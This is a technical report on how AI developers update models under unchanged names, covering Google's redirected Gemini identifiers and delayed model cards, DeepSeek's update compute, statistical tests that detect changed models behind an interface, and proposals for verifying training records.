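Google replied on the forum about eight days after the thread began. It thanked developers and said it would consider their feedback on dated models, but it did not restore the March weights or make the promise they wanted. In *Massive Regression*, another thread on the same forum, a product manager for the Gemini API committed Google to giving early notice before switching anything and to publishing clear guidelines on identifier stability when the stable versions came out.

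Google did give notice of the next switch, announcing on 5 June that it would redirect the 05-06 identifier to the stable version three weeks later. That day it also redirected preview-03-25, which neither of the changelog's advance notices had mentioned. That identifier had now pointed to three different models in twelve weeks. The guidelines in the July 2026 documentation have rules for each release stage but still none for dates.

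### Why a moved date is worse than a moved alias

Careful researchers can tell from an alias such as chatgpt-4o-latest that the model may change, so they know to record the date of each test. A dated identifier seems to make this precaution unnecessary, so researchers are more likely to leave the date out.

If a researcher had run half of a LiveCodeBench test under preview-03-25 on 5 May 2025 and the other half on 7 May, the combined score would have been about 73%, based on Google's scores for the two versions, and would have been wrong for both. A researcher who compared preview-03-25 with preview-05-06 after 6 May to measure the update's effect would have compared the May model with itself, and would naturally have concluded that the update changed almost nothing.

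Something similar apparently happened on a public test of how well models remember long fiction. A developer in the protest thread noticed that the two preview identifiers had nearly identical results, while exp-03-25 scored much higher. Developers also reported that the Aider benchmark's team had found a mistake in its cost figure for the March model but could not rerun the test, because the identifier now pointed to a different model.

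The same problem affects compute records, since an estimate listed under "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25" could refer to the cumulative compute of any of three models. Saved server responses would show which model a test had used if they included the version field. Without that field, a researcher would need to know both the date of the test and the Google service it used.

Even specialists' records can be unclear about which month's preview they cover. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (Jun 2025)* gives an index score of 141 for a model it describes as "a May 2025 preview version". Google released previews in both months, so either the title or the description is wrong.

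### A model card three weeks after release

Google published no safety documentation when it released the experimental version on 25 March 2025. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google still had not published a model card, its counterpart to OpenAI's system cards. A Google spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming", a statement Google had first given Fortune a week earlier. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after the release.

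PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* reports that Google's defence was that it considered the release "experimental", as its head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch on 3 April. This defence became much weaker the next day, when Google began charging for what appears to have been the same model under the preview label. "Experimental" described the terms on which Google offered the model and gave little indication of how capable or widely available it was. The model card came out 12 days after the paid release, by which time Google had already opened the model to free users of the Gemini app.

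When the card appeared, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes his suspicion that Google had not finished its safety tests before the release. He said Google might instead have finished them and been withholding the results until a full launch. Google called the suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate" and said a fuller report would follow "once per model family".

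PauseAI, a campaign group, argued that Google had broken the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. One commitment was to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Google's late report does not show that it broke this commitment, since a company can test a model without publishing the results. PauseAI's argument is stronger on the commitment to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in the assessment. The first card did not mention external testers. According to PauseAI, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" on 28 April but never said who they were or whether any government was involved.

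For same-name updates, the phrase "once per model family" matters more than the three weeks. Bankston worried that Google would stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, which can behave very differently from the model they come from. Google documented the May update only in part.

#### Two models in one card

Google revised the card on 9 May to cover both versions and added a footnote about their names. The model called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" in the April card was now "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)", and "Preview" now meant the May version. Anyone quoting the card therefore needs to give its date as well as its title. Google changed the names again in the card for the stable release to distinguish the versions more clearly.

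The revision also changed the March version's scores, although the model itself had not changed. Google measures how well a model follows instructions while remaining safe, and reports the result relative to the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. In April, the March version scored 12.6% above that baseline. In May, it scored only 4.3% above the baseline because Google had improved its tests, while the May version scored 10.9% above it. The update therefore improved the model's score on the same tests, although comparing April's 12.6% with May's 10.9% would suggest a decline. Google warns in the card that the new results are not directly comparable with old ones.

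Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google repeated only some of its tests for dangerous cybersecurity capabilities on the May version, which solved 22 of 48 challenges in one set, compared with 21 for the March version. The card lists "N/A" for the May version in the other risk areas, such as biological weapons. Google relied on the March results, which had made it confident that the update was unlikely to reach a dangerous level. This is a reasonable shortcut if the update was small, but the card gives no figure for the update's size.

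Neither edition's hardware section gives a compute figure for either version. Google says that it trained Gemini 2.5 Pro on TPUs, its own AI chips, but not how many it used or for how long. The card also describes the model as a mixture of experts but doesn't give the number of active parameters, which the formula from the first section requires. Its description of the model as "the next iteration in the Gemini 2.0 series" might mean that Google continued training from Gemini 2.0's weights, or only that it reused the design.

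### Gemini 3 Pro and the alias that outlived it

Google released gemini-3-pro-preview on 18 November 2025, this time with no date in the identifier. In January 2026 it pointed the alias gemini-pro-latest to this model. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview followed on 19 February, and a week later Google announced that it would shut down the older preview on 9 March, which gave users 11 days' notice. By July, Google's documentation promised at least two weeks, but Google may have adopted that rule after the announcement, or emailed customers before it updated the changelog.

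On 9 March the changelog recorded that Google had shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview and that gemini-3-pro-preview now pointed to gemini-3.1-pro-preview. Requests to the old name therefore went to a model with a different version number, whereas the 2025 redirection had stayed within Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The changelog has no further entry for gemini-pro-latest up to early September 2026, so it is unclear what happened to this alias. Google may have moved it without recording the change, or left it pointing to the old identifier, in which case one alias pointed to another.

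Google doesn't redirect every preview it retires. When it shut down gemini-2.5-flash-lite-preview-09-2025 in March 2026 and gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview in May, it told developers which model to use instead and left them to switch themselves. Google does not explain in the changelog why it redirected Gemini 3 Pro but not these two models.

Between 19 May and 2 September 2026, Google released stable versions of its cheaper Flash models Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, each with its own identifier. The changelog has no compute figures for these either, but the separate identifiers make it much less likely that a test result recorded under gemini-3.7-flash belongs to another model, unless Google later redirects that name too.

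## DeepSeek's dated releases: updates whose size can be estimated

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, publishes its models' weights and some of its training figures, so outsiders can calculate details of its updates that they can only guess for GPT-4o or Claude. Like OpenAI and Google, it updates models without renaming them. In 2025 it replaced DeepSeek-V3, its general model, and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, with versions whose names differed only by a date.

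| Release | Date | Training figures DeepSeek has published |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | 14.8 trillion tokens, 2.788 million GPU-hours |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 147,000 GPU-hours |
| V3-0324 | 25 March 2025 | None in the release note |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | "Increased computational resources", no amount |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 839 billion further tokens |

A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. DeepSeek still uses dated names. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (2026) describes a version that appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 30 July 2026.

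### The original run

V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The formula from the first section gives 6 × (3.7×10¹⁰) × (1.48×10¹³) = 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives DeepSeek's own figure of about 250 billion training operations per token, compared with 222 billion from the formula. The difference comes from attention, which takes about 31 billion operations per token given V3's 61 layers, 128 attention heads per layer and sequences of 4,096 tokens. Including attention brings the pre-training total to 3.7×10²⁴ FLOP.

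Leaving attention out of compute estimates causes a smaller error for other developers' models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts attention at only about 2% of Beam's pre-training compute, because each token attended only to tokens in the same document during training. DeepSeek packed documents together without this separation.

Multiplying GPU-hours by chip speed gives the same total, 3.7×10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek used 2.664 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips for pre-training, and Zhao and colleagues report a speed of 385 trillion operations per second per chip, 39% of the peak.

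This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the speed of 385 trillion operations per second already depends on the estimate of 250 billion operations per token. That speed comes from the 39% figure, which is the model FLOPs utilisation. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines this as tokens per second times operations per token, divided by the chip's peak speed. The check does confirm that the number of tokens is consistent with the number of chip-hours. At DeepSeek's measured rate of 272.8 billion tokens a day, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, and 2,048 chips running for 54 days use about 2.67 million chip-hours.

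### V3-0324 and the extra 14 billion parameters

In its release note for V3-0324, DeepSeek (2025) claimed better reasoning, web design and tool use. It also said that "API usage remains unchanged", so developers did not have to change their programs. The reported gains were large for an update that kept its name. Scores rose from 59.1% to 68.4% on GPQA and from 39.6% to 59.4% on AIME, a US school mathematics competition.

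TechNode's *DeepSeek upgrades V3 model with more parameters, open-source shift* (2025) reported that the new version had 685 billion parameters, up from 671 billion. A real increase would have required more than ordinary tuning.

The apparent growth in V3's parameter count almost certainly comes from counting an extra module that the model had from the start. This single-layer module predicts one more token ahead, and DeepSeek can discard it when running the model. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) gives 11.5 billion parameters for each of V3's mixture-of-experts layers and 0.93 billion for the embedding matrix. One such layer, with copies of the embedding matrix and the equally large output matrix, has about 13.4 billion parameters, which is nearly all of the apparent increase. DeepSeek later gave 671 billion again as the parameter count for V3.1.

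An unofficial site's *Model Overview* attributes V3-0324 to better post-training on an unchanged architecture. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much compute the update used. DeepSeek used 5,000 GPU-hours to post-train the original V3, less than 0.2% of that model's training total. Even ten times as much would have been under 2%.

### V3.1: one update, several sizes

V3.1 is the best-documented of the updates. DeepSeek states that it started from "the original V3 base checkpoint" and trained on long documents, first in sequences of 32,000 tokens and then of 128,000, so that the model could handle longer inputs. The first phase used 630 billion tokens and the second 209 billion. The formula gives 6 × (3.7×10¹⁰) × (8.39×10¹¹) = 1.9×10²³ FLOP, or 5.7% of V3's pre-training compute.

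The token counts are consistent with DeepSeek's published figures for the original V3. DeepSeek extended that model in the same way, with 1,000 training steps in each phase, and the published batch sizes imply about 63 billion tokens per phase. DeepSeek describes the new phases as 10 and 3.3 times as long, which gives about 630 billion and 208 billion tokens.

But the formula works badly for this update, because the missing attention cost grows with the length of the sequence. Scaling up the attention cost from pre-training gives:

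| | Pre-training | 32K phase | 128K phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 14.8 trillion | 630 billion | 209 billion |
| Operations per token from the formula | 222 billion | 222 billion | 222 billion |
| Attention operations per token | 31 billion | 246 billion | 982 billion |
| Total (FLOP) | 3.7×10²⁴ | 2.9×10²³ | 2.5×10²³ |

By this count, the update took about 5.5×10²³ FLOP, or 15% of pre-training compute, nearly three times the simple estimate. This assumes that DeepSeek again let attention run across document boundaries. If it kept documents separate, the true figure is lower.

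DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours also suggest a figure higher than 5.7%. The original extension took 119,000 GPU-hours for 126 billion tokens, more than five times as many hours per token as pre-training. At the same efficiency, V3.1's extension would have taken between 470,000 and 790,000 GPU-hours, depending on how the original hours were split between the two phases. That is 18–30% of the pre-training hours, although DeepSeek may have made its software faster in the meantime.

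These figures are all minimums for the whole update, because DeepSeek does not say how much post-training followed. It attributes V3.1's better tool use to post-training, and V3.1 scored 66.0% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 45.4% for V3-0324.

By naming the parent checkpoint, DeepSeek also made V3.1's lineage clear, which OpenAI did not do for GPT-4o. V3.1 branches from the original base model, so its cumulative compute excludes V3-0324's post-training. The "original V3 base checkpoint" could date from before or after the first context extension, but the difference is small, about 3×10²² FLOP on the simple formula.

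V3.1 then got an update of its own. DeepSeek's documentation lists a "DeepSeek V3.1 Update" on 22 September 2025, a month after the release.

### R1-0528: more computation, no amount

DeepSeek called R1-0528 a "minor version upgrade". According to the model card, copied on Hugging Face as *DeepSeek-R1-0528*, the improvement came from more compute and better algorithms during post-training. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek R1-0528 arrives in powerful open source challenge to OpenAI o3* reports that accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 70% to 87.5%. The testing company Artificial Analysis raised the model's score on its combined index from 60 to 68, about the same increase as from OpenAI's o1 to o3. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis attributed the gain mainly to more reinforcement learning.

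The base model apparently stayed the same. *DeepSeek-R1's update leads all open models* describes R1-0528 as a fine-tuned version of the V3 from late 2024 and lists its fine-tuning data and methods as undisclosed.

The original R1 gives some idea of the possible scale. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) breaks down its training:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Share of V3's total |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, a separate model trained by reinforcement learning alone | 101,000 | 3.6% |
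| Creating data for supervised fine-tuning | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| R1 itself | 41,000 | 1.5% |
| Total | 147,000 | 5.3% |

DeepSeek used about 29 times as much machine time on this project as on V3's post-training, although both are called post-training. Only the 41,000 hours in the third row went into training R1's weights. Whether the rest counts toward R1's total depends on the counting rule, as it does for any model whose developer trains a second model while developing it.

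If "increased" means more than the original R1 run, R1-0528 took over 41,000 hours. Repeating the whole R1 project would have taken another 5.3% of V3's hours, and a project ten times as large would have taken 53%. The 128 days between the two releases hardly narrow this range, because the 512 chips DeepSeek had used for R1 could have run for a combined 1.57 million hours in that time, 56% of V3's total.

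GPU-hours are also less reliable for estimating FLOP in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. Zhao and colleagues write that how fast the model generates samples is a critical bottleneck in reinforcement learning. Chips that wait for samples add GPU-hours but no operations. R1's 147,000 GPU-hours would come to 2×10²³ FLOP at V3's pre-training speed, but this estimate is probably too high.

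Nobody outside DeepSeek could have made even this comparison when R1-0528 came out. The company first disclosed R1's cost, equivalent to $294,000, months later with the *Nature* version of its paper, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

### What two sets of weights can show

Anyone with enough storage can download V3 and V3-0324 and compare them number by number. The weights come as named tables. V3's embedding table, for example, has 129,280 rows of 7,168 numbers. If all the tables in two models have the same names and dimensions, the models have the same architecture. A shared architecture doesn't prove a common origin, because another company could train a new model with the same published design.

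The values themselves are better evidence of ancestry. DeepSeek started V3 from small random numbers. Two models that start from different random numbers end up with almost no correlation between corresponding weights, even if they behave alike, while a tuned model normally stays close to its parent. A high correlation between V3-Base and V3-0324 would therefore rule out a new base model trained from scratch. The same test would answer the question left open about GPT-4 Turbo and the November 2024 GPT-4o, but OpenAI has not published their weights. (Outsiders can look for ancestry through a model's answers alone, with much less certainty.)

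A developer can reorder the experts in a layer without changing the model's output, so a researcher may have to match them up before comparing weights. DeepSeek trained V3.1 with a different scaling format for its 8-bit weights, and rounding alone can therefore change the stored values. Rounding can also hide small changes. Neighbouring values in a common 8-bit format are 7–12% apart, so a weight that training moved by 1% may look unchanged.

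A researcher can also see which parts of the model changed, and this gives some evidence of how the developer trained the update. If the embedding table is identical in both versions but the expert layers differ, the developer probably froze the embeddings. But the total distance between the two sets of weights is not a reliable measure of training compute, for several reasons.

The most important of them is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. DeepSeek kept it at 2.2×10⁻⁴ for most of V3's pre-training and ended at 7.3×10⁻⁶, a thirtieth of that. With the training algorithm DeepSeek used, a single step can move a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. Moving a weight by 0.001 therefore takes at least five steps at the higher rate, or about 300 million tokens at V3's full batch size. At the lower rate it takes at least about 140 steps, or 9 billion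 tokens. Because the FLOP per token stayed the same, the same movement needs nearly 30 times as much compute at the lower rate.

Even with a known learning rate, the distance the weights moved gives only a lower bound on the amount of training, because steps in different directions cancel out. This matters especially when a developer repeats data. Each pass over the same text uses as much compute as the first, but the model already predicts most of the text on later passes, so the steps may move the weights little overall.

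Some of the compute used in reinforcement learning leaves no trace in the weights. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek had a version of R1 generate candidate answers and kept only the best for further tuning. The discarded answers took compute to generate but had no effect on the weights. Answers that the developer keeps can also leave no trace, because GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1, compares several attempts at the same question and has nothing to reinforce if they all get the same score.

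### Subtracting estimates for closed models

Epoch AI has three ways to estimate the training compute of closed models, which all appeared in earlier sections. V3 is a useful test of them because its training compute is known to be about 3.7×10²⁴ FLOP.

| Method | What it would give for V3 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Active parameters and tokens | 3.3×10²⁴ |
| Chip-hours, assuming 30–50% utilisation | 2.8–4.7×10²⁴ |
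| Benchmark scores, with the average error of a factor of 2.2 | 1.7–8.1×10²⁴ |

The first method works well when a developer publishes both counts, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not done so for the models in this history. The second requires a good estimate of utilisation. Beam's pre-training averaged only 18% utilisation, including time lost to restarts, so assuming 40% would overestimate its compute by a factor of 2.2. Eight-bit training can also cause errors, because chips have about twice the peak speed at that precision and Zhao and colleagues calculated V3's 39% utilisation from the 16-bit peak.

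These ranges are reasonable for a single model, but they are too wide for estimating an update by subtracting one version's estimate from another's. V3.1's context extension took at most about 5.5×10²³ FLOP by the counts above, while the chip-hour range is 1.9×10²⁴ FLOP wide and the benchmark range 6.4×10²⁴. If V3 were estimated at 5×10²⁴ FLOP and V3.1 at 3×10²⁴, both estimates would be within a factor of 1.5 of the truth, which is very good for the benchmark method. Yet subtracting them would give −2×10²⁴ FLOP for the update, which is impossible.

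If each estimate is accurate to within a factor of f and the errors are independent, the ratio between the two versions is accurate only to within a factor of about f^√2. For Epoch AI's best grade, where f is 3, that factor is 4.7, so the later version would need almost five times the compute of the earlier one before the difference was clear. For GPT-4's grade, where f is 31, the factor is about 130. Even the 30% error that the European Commission allows in developers' own estimates is larger than V3.1's extension.

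Subtracting one compute estimate from the other can work if both have the same errors. For V3 and V3.1, an error in the number of active parameters cancels out of the simple formula, so the update's share is 839 billion tokens divided by 14.8 trillion, whatever the model's size. But this calculation requires the update's token count, which can be used to estimate the update's compute directly, without subtraction.

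Errors in the benchmark method are much less likely to cancel, because an update changes how well a model performs for a given amount of compute. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 39.2% for V3, though the R1 project used 5.3% as many GPU-hours as V3. Scores also depend on the test. DeepSeek reports a LiveCodeBench score of 49.2% for V3-0324 in that model's card and 43.0% in the V3.1 card, which specifies problems from August 2024 to May 2025.

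Even perfect estimates would miss some updates. If a developer trains a new base model of the same size on the same amount of data, the difference in estimated training compute is zero, although the update took as much compute as the original run.

Recording the update compute directly is safer, and Epoch AI's column for fine-tuning compute allows this. For V3.1, a researcher could enter 5.5×10²³ FLOP for the context extension, note how attention was counted, and leave the post-training compute blank. For the January 2025 version of GPT-4o, which has its own record at Epoch AI, OpenAI disclosed no token count, so the update compute should stay blank.

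## Tests for a changed model behind an interface, and checks on training records

Anyone can download two DeepSeek versions and compare their weights. With GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, an outsider can only send prompts and study the replies. An outsider can detect a tiny change in the weights this way, but can learn much less about what kind of change it was and can't reliably tell how much compute it took.

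### Comparing samples of replies

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so two different replies to one prompt don't show that the model changed. The tester has to compare many replies from each version. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a two-sample test, a standard statistical tool for deciding whether two sets of observations come from the same source. It has four steps:

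1. The tester chooses a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25, each asking the model to continue a short passage from Wikipedia.
2. The tester collects about ten replies to each prompt from a reference model and ten from the model under test, each up to 50 tokens long. For a same-name update, the reference is the same interface at an earlier date.
3. A program takes pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token. It compares the average count within each sample with the average between samples.
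4. The program mixes the two samples, splits them at random into new groups and repeats the calculation many times. If random groups almost never differ as much as the real samples, the two models are probably different.

Suppose two old replies match at 20 of 50 positions on average, two new replies also match at 20, and an old and a new reply match at 17. The measure of difference is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. It would be close to zero if the models were identical. If only 3 in 1,000 random splits reach 6, the tester can be fairly confident that something changed.

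In simulations with five open-weight models, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for versions that had been quantised (their weights stored at lower numerical precision to save memory) or watermarked (their replies carrying a hidden statistical mark). This was with ten replies per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The test was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps on 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

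In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one provider) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven produced replies that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers and one whose endpoints passed every test. According to the paper, the company learned of the results only on publication.)

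The second step limits the use of this test on past updates. For the undated versions of GPT-4o that ChatGPT ran, the test works only if someone saved a suitable sample of replies at the time. *DiFR* (2025) describes another method, the rank-based uniformity test, which compares each reply from the interface with about 100 from a reference model that the tester runs locally. This method suits open-weight models such as Llama or DeepSeek, but outsiders can't use it on GPT-4o because they have no local copy.

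### Cheaper tests for constant monitoring

Finding out when an update happened requires repeated testing. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues calculate in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that testing one model every hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about $146 with Gao and colleagues' method and $0.14 with their own.

The saving comes from log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to candidate tokens. Where a provider returns them, they show how likely each of the top 5 to 20 candidates was, whereas a reply shows only the token the model picked. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" several times, ask for one token each time, and average the log probabilities. They average because even identical weights return slightly different values, depending on which chip handles the request and what else the server is processing. They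 then compare the averages from two periods, again using random splits. In their tests on small open-weight models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months in 2025. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 440 false alarms a year for each endpoint, so they counted only jumps of at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average. They found 37 suspected changes. None was at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included gpt-4o-2024-08-06 from June to December. This is good outside evidence that OpenAI keeps its dated snapshots fixed, although this strict threshold could miss small changes. On Microsoft's Azure service, an endpoint named gpt-4o changed once in the same period.

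Most providers don't allow this test. Chauvin and colleagues could reach 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Of these, 23% returned log probabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models and all the available models from xAI. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, which makes the test more expensive there.

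*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the reply itself. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At a temperature near zero, the model picks each of the tied tokens about half the time. If an update raises one token's score by 0.05, the odds at a temperature of 0.01 go from even to about 150 to 1, and the other token almost never appears. The method deliberately uses the same exaggeration of small changes that reversed GPT-4's answers about prime numbers in 2023.

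Such prompts are easy to find. The tester sends short random prompts three times each and keeps those whose answers vary. Of 131 endpoints, 78% had at least one such prompt. The tester then samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference, and three times each at every later check. When two answers are equally likely, three samples match by chance a quarter of the time, but all five prompts would each give three matching answers in only about one check in a thousand.

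Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many parameters, much as Google had redirected its dated Gemini identifier. The method doesn't work on reasoning models if the provider hides their reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token the model produces.

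### Changes without training

An alarm from any of these tests is not evidence that anyone trained the model. Of the 37 suspected changes in the 2025 monitoring, 34 affected open-weight models, and a provider can easily change how it runs weights that someone else trained. In one case only the text of the tokens changed, not their probabilities, probably because the provider had altered the tokenizer, which converts between tokens and text. Two providers declined to explain the changes, and two others didn't answer.

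Quantisation does change the stored weights, but it takes no further training. A new system prompt leaves them alone. So do faults in the software and hardware that run the model, and these can be hard to diagnose even from inside the company. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults, which overlapped in August and September 2025:

- From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change in how the company spread traffic between servers raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
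- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally made very unlikely tokens likely. Some people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
- In late August, new code for choosing tokens exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates a model's code into instructions for the chip. The bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected two other models.

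Anthropic attributed the degraded answers to these faults alone and denied ever lowering quality because of demand. By its account, it used no compute to update the model, although users saw real changes under an unchanged name. Anthropic's own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

With 0.8% of requests misrouted, an outside tester who took 250 samples would expect two bad replies, too few to notice. But the misrouting was "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to the wrong server would probably keep reaching it. One tester could therefore have seen a large change on a day when another saw none.

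Comparing platforms would have helped, because misrouting affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and far fewer on Google's, and the wrong setting of 25 August affected neither service. If a model changes on one platform but not on others that are supposed to run the same weights, a serving fault is the more likely cause. This isn't conclusive, because a developer can update one service before another, as Google apparently did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

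### What kind of change was it?

*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) shows that a model's probabilities also carry a signature of its final layer, which the tests above do not use.

Before choosing a token, a typical model summarises the text so far in a vector whose length is the model's width, usually a few thousand numbers. The final layer multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix to score every token in the vocabulary, perhaps 100,000 tokens. Since all the scores are computed from a few thousand numbers, most combinations of scores are impossible.

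In a small model with a width of two and a vocabulary of three tokens, the scores for each output are a point in three-dimensional space, and all these points lie on one flat plane. The final layer sets the plane's angle, so a different prompt only moves the point within the plane, while retraining the final layer tilts the plane. In a real model, the plane has thousands of dimensions. A tester can reconstruct it from slightly more outputs than the model's width, then check whether a later output lies on it.

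Finlayson and colleagues propose reading the result as in the first two columns below. The third applies this to the updates in earlier sections.

| What changed | Proposed reading | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the scores nor the space | No update | A change that these prompts don't reveal |
| The scores, but not the space | New hidden prompt or partial fine-tuning | Any amount of training with the final layer frozen |
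| The space, in only a few dimensions | LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that makes restricted changes | LoRA on other layers would leave the space unchanged |
| The whole space | Full fine-tuning | Continued pre-training or a new base model |

The signature is very sensitive. Finlayson and colleagues found that an output from one checkpoint of a small open-weight model fitted that checkpoint's space but not the spaces of the checkpoints just before and after it. They did not build the test for LoRA, and that test still needs an efficient algorithm.

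The same measurements reveal the model's width. For one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the raw result was about 4,600, but the researchers guessed that the true width was 4,096, a power of two, and that errors explained the excess. Ordinary tuning doesn't alter the width, so a different width after an update would be strong evidence of a new base model. Comparing widths could have helped to settle whether the faster GPT-4o of November 2024 was a smaller model. An unchanged width would not have settled the question, because developers can train a new base model with the old dimensions.

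The method uses two features of the interface, log probabilities and logit bias. Logit bias lets a customer raise the scores of chosen tokens, which brings rare tokens into the short list of probabilities that the provider returns. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that mapping the space of a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost between $410 and $2,724 with log probabilities, and about $16,000 without them. OpenAI appears to have restricted this access in 2024, after another team published a similar technique. Log probabilities were still available for some models in 2025, but Chauvin and colleagues' count doesn't cover logit bias, without which the method doesn't work.

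### Ancestry and training dates

One might expect versions that share a base model to give more similar replies than unrelated models do. Gao and colleagues used their measure of difference to compare 13 models and found that models from the same family were usually closer than models of the same size. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 were close, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and a preview of GPT-4 were not.

This is only weak evidence of ancestry, because Gao and colleagues attribute the clustering to training data, which separately trained base models can share. The measure can also miss a real relationship. The version of Llama 3 8B served by Perplexity differed from Meta's weights by 0.03 on the measure's scale, as much as Llama 3 8B differed from GPT-3.5 Turbo. If Perplexity really was serving Llama, the difference came from changes in how it ran the model.

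*Dated Data* (2024) covers other tests, which try to date a model's training data without relying on the developer's stated cutoff. One approach uses documents that exist in many dated versions, such as Wikipedia articles. If a model predicts the March 2023 version of an article better than earlier or later versions, its training data probably included a copy from around that time. Repeating this over thousands of articles gives a much better estimate than asking the model about a single event, such as a television host's death.

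This requires the probability of every token in a given document, and an interface that returns only the top few candidates will often omit the token needed. With a closed model, testers usually have to ask about dated events instead. Either way, the cutoff date doesn't show how many tokens the developer used, as with GPT-4o's move to a June 2024 cutoff.

### Why replies cannot reveal the compute

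Change-detection tests are so sensitive that they give almost the same alarm for updates of very different sizes. One training step on a 500-token conversation takes 6×10¹⁴ FLOP for the model in the first section's worked example. Training a new base model takes 1.8×10²⁵ FLOP, thirty billion times as much. If the results on small models carry over to large ones, the tests would often detect both updates.

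Measuring how far a model has moved doesn't show how much computation the update used. Chauvin and colleagues compared LoRA with ordinary fine-tuning on a small Qwen model. After 256 steps of LoRA, the weights had moved about as far as after one step of ordinary fine-tuning, although the LoRA run took well over a hundred times as much computation. Distances between replies are even less informative, because they also depend on the choice of prompts and the serving software.

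Even a better test of a model's replies couldn't establish how much compute went into training it. The replies depend on the model's final weights, its instructions and the way the provider runs it, not on how the developer arrived at those weights. In the first section's example of reinforcement learning, generating the attempted answers took most of the compute. Another developer who already had the chosen answers could run the same training and get identical weights for 1.2×10²² FLOP instead of 5.2×10²², and no test could distinguish the two models.

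### Re-running part of a training record

To measure an update's compute, an inspector needs evidence of the training itself. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way to provide it in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). He wanted governments to be able to check, without seeing trade secrets, that companies and other countries follow rules on large training runs.

His proposal has three parts. Each AI chip occasionally saves a copy of the part of the model in its memory and logs a hash of that copy, a short code that practically no other data would produce. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints saved during training. Governments track who owns the chips, so that a developer can't train on chips nobody knows about.

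The inspector needs to repeat only parts of the training run. For some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, the inspector starts from the first, trains on the recorded data, and checks that the result is very close to the second. It won't be identical, because of small hardware variations. Both sides would do this on a cluster of chips that they trust, with no outside connection, so that the developer's data stays secret.

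For the continued pre-training in the worked example, the transcript would cover 2×10¹² tokens, perhaps in 200 segments of 10¹⁰ tokens each. Re-running ten segments would take 5% of the update compute, or three and a half days on 1,000 H100s. Once the inspector accepts the transcript, they can calculate the compute from the number of tokens and parameters. The first checkpoint also identifies the parent model, which OpenAI didn't name for any of its GPT-4o updates.

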